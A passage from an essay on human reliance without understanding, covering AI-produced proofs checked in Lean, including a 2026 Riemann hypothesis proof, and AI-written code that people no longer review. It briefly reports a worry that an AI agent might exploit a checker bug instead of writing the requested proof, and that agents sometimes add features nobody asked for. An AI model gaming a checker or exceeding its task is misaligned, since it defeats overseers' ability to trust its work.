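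In other ways she is worse off. If her target is wrong, she may have a stroke several years later, but she was at risk of one anyway. Her doctor would have as little reason to blame the program as Henrich's cook had to blame the boiled roots. A new version may also differ from the old one in a way that nobody knew mattered, as the purer Fogbank did, and then the old version's record is a poor guide. Testers can catch both problems if they follow enough patients for long enough and start again after each major change, but this is slow and expensive, and a company with a better-scoring version ready will be impatient to release it.

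The program may also displace understanding that people already have. Surgeons who adopted ether had no earlier theory of painless surgery to forget, but the members of a guideline panel can give at least some of the reasons for a target. If a program replaces them and they stop practising, their successors may be unable to give any. That would be closer to the retirement of the Fogbank staff than to the arrival of ether.

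If the program understands what no human does, people's ignorance also differs from the case of ether, when everyone was equally ignorant. Everyone would be in the patient's position, relying on something that knows more than they do and whose reasons no human can assess. Patients have always relied on doctors in this way, but they could get a second opinion from another human who understood the subject. If the program understands nothing and has only picked up patterns that work, the woman's position is much more like that of someone taking lithium.

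AI is therefore no worse than these older practices when its mistakes show quickly and people know what to look for. It is worse when the mistakes take a long time to show or are easy to blame on something else, unless somebody does the long-term testing that the cassava cooks could not do.

### Rewording premise 2

Ether, lithium and cassava are plain counterexamples to premise 2 as it stands, and Fogbank shows that even the people who make a thing may not know why it works. A version that fits the history would be:

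*In past chains, humans usually understood the matter, at least part by part. Where they did not, they usually understood the practice, the trial or the signs of failure well enough to notice when something had gone wrong, and nobody else had the explanation they lacked.*

Both uses of "usually" are necessary, the first because of the drugs and the second because of cassava.

The rewording makes premise 4, that dependence on AI differs in kind, harder to defend. An AI result that works for reasons nobody knows is no longer enough to support the premise, since doctors have used lithium for three-quarters of a century without knowing why it works. A defender needs a chain of reliance in which people cannot recognise failure even with good testing, or one in which a machine has an explanation that no human has.

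## Machine-made proofs, from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best place to test premise 3, the claim that some chains of reliance running through AI do not end with a human who understands. A doctor's evidence that a drug works is never complete, so it is hard to separate her doubts about the drug from her ignorance of how it works. But a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if nobody has grasped the ideas in it. Mathematicians can then be as sure of a theorem as they are of anything and still have no idea why it is true. AI systems produced hundreds of new proofs in 2026, but philosophers began arguing about computers in proofs almost 50 years earlier, over the four-colour theorem for maps.

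### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. Mathematicians had suspected this since the 1850s, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and took one with the fewest regions. They then listed well over a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they showed that replacing it with something smaller gives a map that needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needed five. That colouring can then be turned into a four-colouring of the original map, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five.

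Appel and Haken found the list of arrangements largely by hand, but checking them took more than 1,000 hours of computer time. They understood the strategy and what the program was doing. A patient reader could check one of the simpler arrangements on paper, but nobody could check them all that way.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Mathematicians accepted part of the new proof because a computer had run and given the right output, which Tymoczko compared to the result of an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs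 are ordinary, but he later omits steps that he says are too long to write down, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for relying on computers. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only how people find out that it is one, so using a computer to find out does not change what a proof is.

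This chain ended in people who understood the method but had not gone through all the cases. They could still say in outline why four colours are enough, and could have explained any simple case that a sceptic picked. But they could not say why all the arrangements should turn out well, beyond the fact that each one does. In 2005, Georges Gonthier greatly reduced the worry about errors in the program by checking the entire proof, including the computer's part, with a proof assistant.

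### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Users write definitions, theorem statements and proofs as code. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones. New proofs can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

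Translating an ordinary proof into this form used to be slow. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work to formalise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The result had 13 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but it followed a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Specialists already understood that proof, so the length of the Lean code does not show whether anyone understands the theorem.

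In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains that people still have to check whether a Lean proof's formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

A formal statement can easily be wrong. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will process the statement without an error, though it will not accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof that does not establish the intended theorem.

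Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can usually catch such mistakes, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard counted about 5,600 crucial lines, and he had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones defining the sporadic groups. The code may also correctly state a theorem other than the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

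The written proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a difference in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Someone who understands the written proof may therefore still not understand the argument that passed the check.

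The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, but it is still software. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. The usual safeguard is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it works.

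People need to understand the statement, its definitions and the checker, but not the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI released and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a suitable number s is the infinite sum

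ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers for which this sum makes no sense. The hypothesis is that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. This would limit the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis holds, the error for numbers up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

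Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right setting for the real problem.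 For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of about √X "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

Claude came up with tens of such surprises and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He announced the complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and admitted he had little expertise in one of the main theories it uses. Alpöge seemed the person most likely to be the last link in the chain, the one who understood the proof and could explain it to everyone else, but by his own account he could not yet do so.

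Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. In his announcement, he said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and newspapers were still repeating that figure in December. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he suspected that most of the material was unnecessary.

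### A day of checking

The experts who run Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained one that number theorists had vetted. Nobody had to rely on Alpöge or Claude to state the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including Breitner's, then accepted the proof, working from an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

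According to the online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the rest contain the proof. A person could read those two files in a short sitting. Reading everything at five seconds a line, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 12 years. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker finished checking the exported proof in under 28 minutes.

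A much shorter version followed on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it the next day. At five seconds a line, someone could read this version in 13 working days, so length is no longer the main obstacle. But they might accept every line and still not understand how the argument works. Sernau's team also made an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long.

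Tymoczko's objection therefore has less force in one respect than it had in 1976. Mathematicians then depended on programs that Appel and Haken had used for this one purpose, whereas the Riemann proof has passed general-purpose checkers written by independent programmers. Its correctness still rests partly on something like an experiment, because someone has to run the checkers on real machines, but few experiments are as easy to repeat. But the gap in understanding is much larger than it was in 1976, when Appel and Haken could explain their strategy from the start.

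### What people understand so far

"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register a few days after the announcement, in a remark McBurnett quotes. The mathematician Terence Tao announced the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), together with two other AI-assisted results, and ranked the three by how "digested" they were. A human-readable proof that an idealised fluid can develop a singularity came first, and the Riemann proof came last. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

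People have since worked out its overall shape. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three stages:

1. Number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The bound holds throughout long ranges, each running from some large number Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.
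2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would push these sums above the bound somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is ½. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left either.

Specialists understand the last two stages well. The difficulty is almost all in the first, where the theta lifts come in.

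Rubinstein and three AI systems wrote a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, and got stuck in the same place. They derive the hypothesis from a central inequality and two estimates. They prove the estimates, but only reduce the inequality to 13 claims in classical terms, none of which they prove outright. They also specify which facts they take from the Lean code. McBurnett lists two other attempts from November: a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also from Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola and Claude, who specify the steps they take on trust. The company Axiom has extended the method to other number systems, though its results still depend on three published theorems that it has not formalised. This shows that the method is usable, but it is weaker evidence that people understand the method, because AI does most of Axiom's work.

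In early December 2026, mathematicians could explain why the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound, but not fully why the bound holds. The chain of reliance ends in people who understand the statement and the checkers but have only an outline of the reasons. This may be enough for someone who uses the hypothesis to prove something else. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". The conclusions of these results are now all theorems. The people who proved the results understand the step from the hypothesis to their own conclusion, much as the doctor in Hardwig's example could understand a step whose starting point came from someone else.

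Premise 3 is therefore true if it means that nobody understands the matter now. If it means that nobody could understand it with feasible effort, the Riemann proof is poor evidence for it. All the steps are public, and within two weeks people had found the hard part, broken it into smaller claims and cut the code by more than 99%. Claude may understand the argument in a way that no human does, though being able to produce a correct proof does not establish this. If it does understand the argument that way, the case differs from ether in 1846, when nobody had the explanation.

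### A readable proof that failed

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that set out to prove the generalised hypothesis without any AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Brian Conrad had studied the draft for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it.

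People using AI models reported problems within about eight hours, according to Torres. Masullo himself considered the draft far from ready. About 90 people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett reports. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The draft therefore assumes what it set out to prove, and it doesn't prove the hypothesis unless someone finds another way to establish that step.

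Masullo's manuscript was written for human readers, and a leading expert had spent months on it, yet it was wrong at the crucial point. Alpöge's manuscript was correct, though nearly unreadable. Being able to follow an argument is some protection against error, but errors are easy to miss in 940 pages. John Walter's mistake in the classification of finite simple groups went unnoticed for 40 years.

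### Must a proof be intelligible?

In September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had begun to ask what AI proofs mean for mathematics. In *After Math* (2026), they asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many say of chess. They responded to the Riemann proof with a sharper argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, which begins from what proofs have traditionally done for mathematicians.

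De Toffoli and Duede argue that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the main ideas that made it true, and could share those ideas with others, who could use them to extend the subject. Readers also did not have to rely on testimony to believe the theorem, because in principle they could check the proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They accept that human proofs contain gaps and mistakes, and that formal proofs avoid many of these. But a computer can check a formal proof without making it intelligible to anyone.

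Their point about testimony is less clear-cut than it seems. Someone who doubts the Riemann proof need not take the Lean community's word for it, because Rubinstein has published scripts for repeating the checks, but running them takes a powerful computer. Buzzard recounts on Xena that when Anthropic asked him to look at its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He checked the proof on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes that Anthropic gave him access to, so he was relying on the company whose proof he was checking. Even people who run a check on their own machines rely on software and hardware. The check gives them a reason to believe that a valid proof exists, but not an understanding of its reasoning.

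It is harder to accept that an unintelligible proof is no proof at all. If that were true, the same 76,000 lines would become a proof once somebody understood them, without a character being changed. The definition would also have to specify who must understand the proof, since many ordinary proofs are intelligible only to a few specialists. Teller's answer to Tymoczko, that how people come to recognise a proof is separate from whether it is valid, works here too. Hales says that consistency and reliability are what matter to him about mathematics, and a formal proof provides both.

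De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive about what mathematicians want from proofs. Almost nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, so few were surprised to learn that it is true. In a March interview that Williams (2026) quotes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or an unsuspected connection between old areas. The Riemann proof may well contain both, but until someone can explain them, other mathematicians can use the theorem but not the ideas behind it.

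Many people expect the explanation to follow. Alpöge hopes for massive simplifications and intends to learn the argument well enough to write it up properly. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, agrees that mathematicians will not be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean, but expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to Torres.

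The progress since November supports their optimism, though two weeks is a short time and the easy parts tend to come first. De Toffoli and Duede could accept all of this progress and still say the job is unfinished. The real disagreement is over whether mathematicians should celebrate now or wait until somebody can explain the bound, which matters less than whether anyone will explain it.

### Rewarding the digestion of proofs

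Tao worries that people may not do it. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well, and an answer would not change their methods much. The problem was valuable largely because working on it could lead to further advances. He feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might "contaminate" it as a source of such advances. Once a famous problem has an answer, people earn less glory for finding the ideas that a human would have needed to solve it.

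Tao wants to change what mathematicians get credit for. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes at length, he called for less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on "proof digestion". By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and eventually finding the right proof to replace the first one. He considers this last stage, canonicalisation, the most valuable. Journals, prizes and careers developed when proofs were scarce, and they reward whoever produces one. When AI makes proofs abundant, those rewards encourage people to produce even more proofs while the digestion remains undone.

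The argument is convincing as far as incentives go. The $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis already shows how badly the old rules fit. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote the prize rules before modern AI and had not decided by 4 December whether Alpöge should get the money. But the rules reward a solution, and there is no $1 million prize for an explanation.

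AI can help with digestion as well, as the guides to the Riemann proof show. Tao calls its record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett also quotes, are more hopeful. They imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made mathematics, with human mathematicians as its interpreters, and they want teaching and exposition to bring the recognition that new theorems bring now. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, but says his views are older than that.)

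Others have tried to write such priorities into professional norms. In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, whose guidelines include following open-science principles and affirming "the humanity of authorship". Heidari and Mohseni read its norms as based on the value of understanding. According to De Toffoli and Duede, many people think AI companies have since ignored several of the guidelines. The Riemann proof is open in that anyone can download and check it, but outsiders cannot repeat the work that led to it because Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude.

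Some of Lean's most experienced users have a related concern about the library that will hold all this mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject, but warns that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Later proofs can cite any theorem in a library, whether or not a human has ever understood it. If AI systems keep building on results that no one has understood, a mathematician who wants to understand a new theorem may first have to work through a long series of older ones.

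The Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to remain unexplained, because so many people want to know why it is true. Less famous theorems are more at risk. About 90 people came forward to examine Masullo's draft within days, but they are unlikely to do the same for each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Some of those results may be correct and useful but go unexplained for decades, even if a good graduate student could understand any one of them in a year.

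## How human understanding drops out of software and skilled work

Unlike mathematicians, who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, most people who pay for software only want it to work, and they rarely pay anyone to explain it. Florian Herrengt describes where this can lead in an August 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Users report a strange bug, and the team is trying for the fourth time to get an AI to fix it. A developer asks the colleague who worked on the feature where its data comes from. The colleague doesn't know and says, "Let me ask Claude." They watch the text fill the screen, and neither can tell whether any of it is true.

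Herrengt presents this as a typical scene, and it may not record a particular incident. When programmers in 1977 needed to know how an old telephone exchange behaved, they went to George, who knew. Herrengt's developer also goes to the right person, but that person has to ask the AI that wrote the code.

A chain of reliance can lose its human in at least four ways:

1. Nobody ever understood the work, because a machine did it and no person studied the result.
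2. Machines produce more than people have time to read.
3. Experts stop practising and lose their skill.
4. Newcomers never acquire the skill, because machines do the work they would have learned from.

Researchers have good figures on how much code people still review and several experiments on learners, but very little evidence on experts.

### Code that nobody studied

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to Wardley's claim that developers who take code from a language model also leave the understanding of it to the model. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a larger board. Half the students, chosen at random, worked with an AI agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.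 Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain piece changed. Finally, all had to add features with only the chatbot to help.

The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code, but did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked. Within the agent group, students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically. These subgroups had only seven and six students, and those who accepted changes file by file knew more to begin with. Even they averaged less than the students who had written their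 own code.

None of these students expected questions about the game or would have to maintain it. Professionals have more reason to study their programs, but they describe the same problem, which they call cognitive debt. Willison says developers take on this debt when AI speeds up their work so much that they lose a sound mental model of what their software does and how it works. The name comes from technical debt, an older term for shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, says cognitive debt is in developers' heads rather than in the code. A team may have lost track of what its code is for even if the code is easy to read.

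Storey describes a student team she coached that, by the seventh or eighth week, could not make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but the bigger problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Willison had a similar experience when he prompted AI to write whole features and didn't read the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects. He also thinks that losing track of the code often doesn't matter. If a piece of code just fetches data and passes it on, a developer can guess how it works and confirm the guess at a glance.

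Storey also describes "intent debt", which, as Fowler (2026) explains in *Fragments*, builds up when a team fails to record the goals and constraints behind a system. With AI-written code, there may be no goal to record. In July, Fowler reported a story from a retreat for software developers about a team that spent three days trying to find out who had requested a feature. No one had, because agents sometimes add features that nobody asked for. The team could presumably work out what the feature did by reading the code, but they would not find a person's reason for wanting it.

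### More code than people can read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic's figure has since risen. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing.

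Figures like these do not measure how much people understand, since an engineer could read every line a machine writes. But some staff at AI laboratories say they no longer do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, and says they now have to ask another copy of the model to read it. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are only three people's remarks, and nobody has published a survey of whether staff at such laboratories understand their code. Anthropic does publish the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", which was 26% in August 2026. Leading means that Claude completes most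 of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

The most detailed measurements come from outside the leading laboratories. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it goes in. The company reached the target after ten months, and by then reviewing looked very different:

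| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The company labelled as AI-written | Near zero | About 90% |
| At least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer commented on | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The fall in human review seems to come from this volume rather than from neglect of AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, and received slightly more comments.

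The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and reveals little about how easy the code will be to maintain. It also doesn't show whether anyone understood the changes, because code that nobody understands can still run well. But a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read the code.

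Human review of AI-written changes is rarer still on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests there get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest.

People who read less code could still keep the understanding that matters most. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Reviewers who leave small errors to a machine may be spending their time well, since design is what Storey's students could not explain. But the interviewees also described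 shallow or skipped reviews, and developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up.

Organisations have set opposite rules on human review of code. Debian, which maintains a free operating system, requires a human to review every change. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If its staff follow that rule, a customer who asks why the software behaves as it does can at best reach someone who understands the tests it passed.

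Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test of what people understand. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, and halt its development if they could not. Together, those people would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, though nobody would have to explain the inner workings of a trained model. Until someone publishes the results of such audits, the evidence is mostly about reviewing, which is only a rough guide to understanding.

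### Experts who stop practising

A doctor performing a colonoscopy looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced such a system and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations and found adenomas in 28.4% of them before the system arrived (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

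This suggests that the doctors became worse at looking once they were used to having help. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so other explanations are possible, such as a change in the mix of patients or the season. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

A larger trial in Norway did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a less well-tested measure than how often they found adenomas. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant difference. The seven less experienced doctors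 went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in this group either. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is gone, in which case it would be more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill. AI also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose skill.

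Even if the Polish result holds up, the doctors lost only some of their ability to find adenomas. They still knew what adenomas are, could explain why a growth is dangerous, and would probably recognise the ones they had missed if someone pointed them out. By contrast, the colleague in Herrengt's scene may be an excellent programmer who has lost no skill but cannot explain this one program.

Heidari and Mohseni draw a similar distinction between comprehension, the ability to explain claims and methods, and capability retention, a community's ability to go on doing the work without depending on a particular AI system. They think heavy reliance on AI threatens capability retention more than comprehension. The two partly overlap, because people also show understanding by spotting errors. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less able to notice when the AI misses one.

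### Newcomers who never learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the best-known experiment on learning. It tested 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those meant to work without AI had used it anyway, so for the main study Shen and Tamkin recruited through a different service and checked screen recordings.

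The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the figure as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one), and Shen and Tamkin think this group learned by dealing with them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

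How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What the programmer did | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The experiment took about an hour and used a library that nobody needed for their job. It shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not whether they would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

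Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it, and some of the advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such studies and reports that, in those that looked at how people used AI, people who asked for explanations or hints tended to learn more than people who asked for finished answers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six trainee doctors, concluded that those who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on their own.

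Outside experiments, people at work may not ask for explanations as often as they could. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) now go to AI first, and most said they learned less deeply this way than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 interviews, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, only about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Some protected themselves with personal rules. One would not use any function without understanding the reason for it.

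Developers have traditionally also learned from code review, but half of those who answered Newman and colleagues' question about it said it was now less useful for picking up new approaches, while 28% disagreed. An "apprenticeship crisis" was among the main findings of the retreat that Fowler attended. If there is such a crisis, it will take years to show, because today's senior engineers learned their trade before AI could do it for them. The shortage of skilled engineers would become obvious when they retired, much as nobody noticed what was missing from the Fogbank recipe until the plant had to make the material again.

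### Asking AI to explain old code

AI may also help companies regain some of their lost understanding of old software, the legacy problem that Wardley conceded. Fowler thinks people overrate AI agents for replacing old systems, but says he has seen compelling evidence that language models help a great deal in understanding old code. At the July retreat, people who keep systems running said AI also helped them by comparing the code with records of what happened during failures.

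Using AI also gives people a new reason to write down what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and putting their unwritten knowledge into words to guide the AI's work. A company that still employs someone like George has the same reason to gather what is in his head and his binders into a written record, which his human successors could also read.

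This evidence is mostly what practitioners say about their own work, and some of them may believe they understand a program because they have read a fluent account of it. Herrengt's two developers also ask an AI to explain code. The difference is whether anyone checks the answer. If Claude says the data comes from a certain table, a developer can open the file, or change an entry in the table and see whether the screen changes. If the answers pass enough of these checks, the developer comes to understand the program. Herrengt thinks his imagined project is too convoluted for anyone on the team even to begin, but he does not say whether an outsider with a month to spare could do better.

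### One team's ignorance and everyone's

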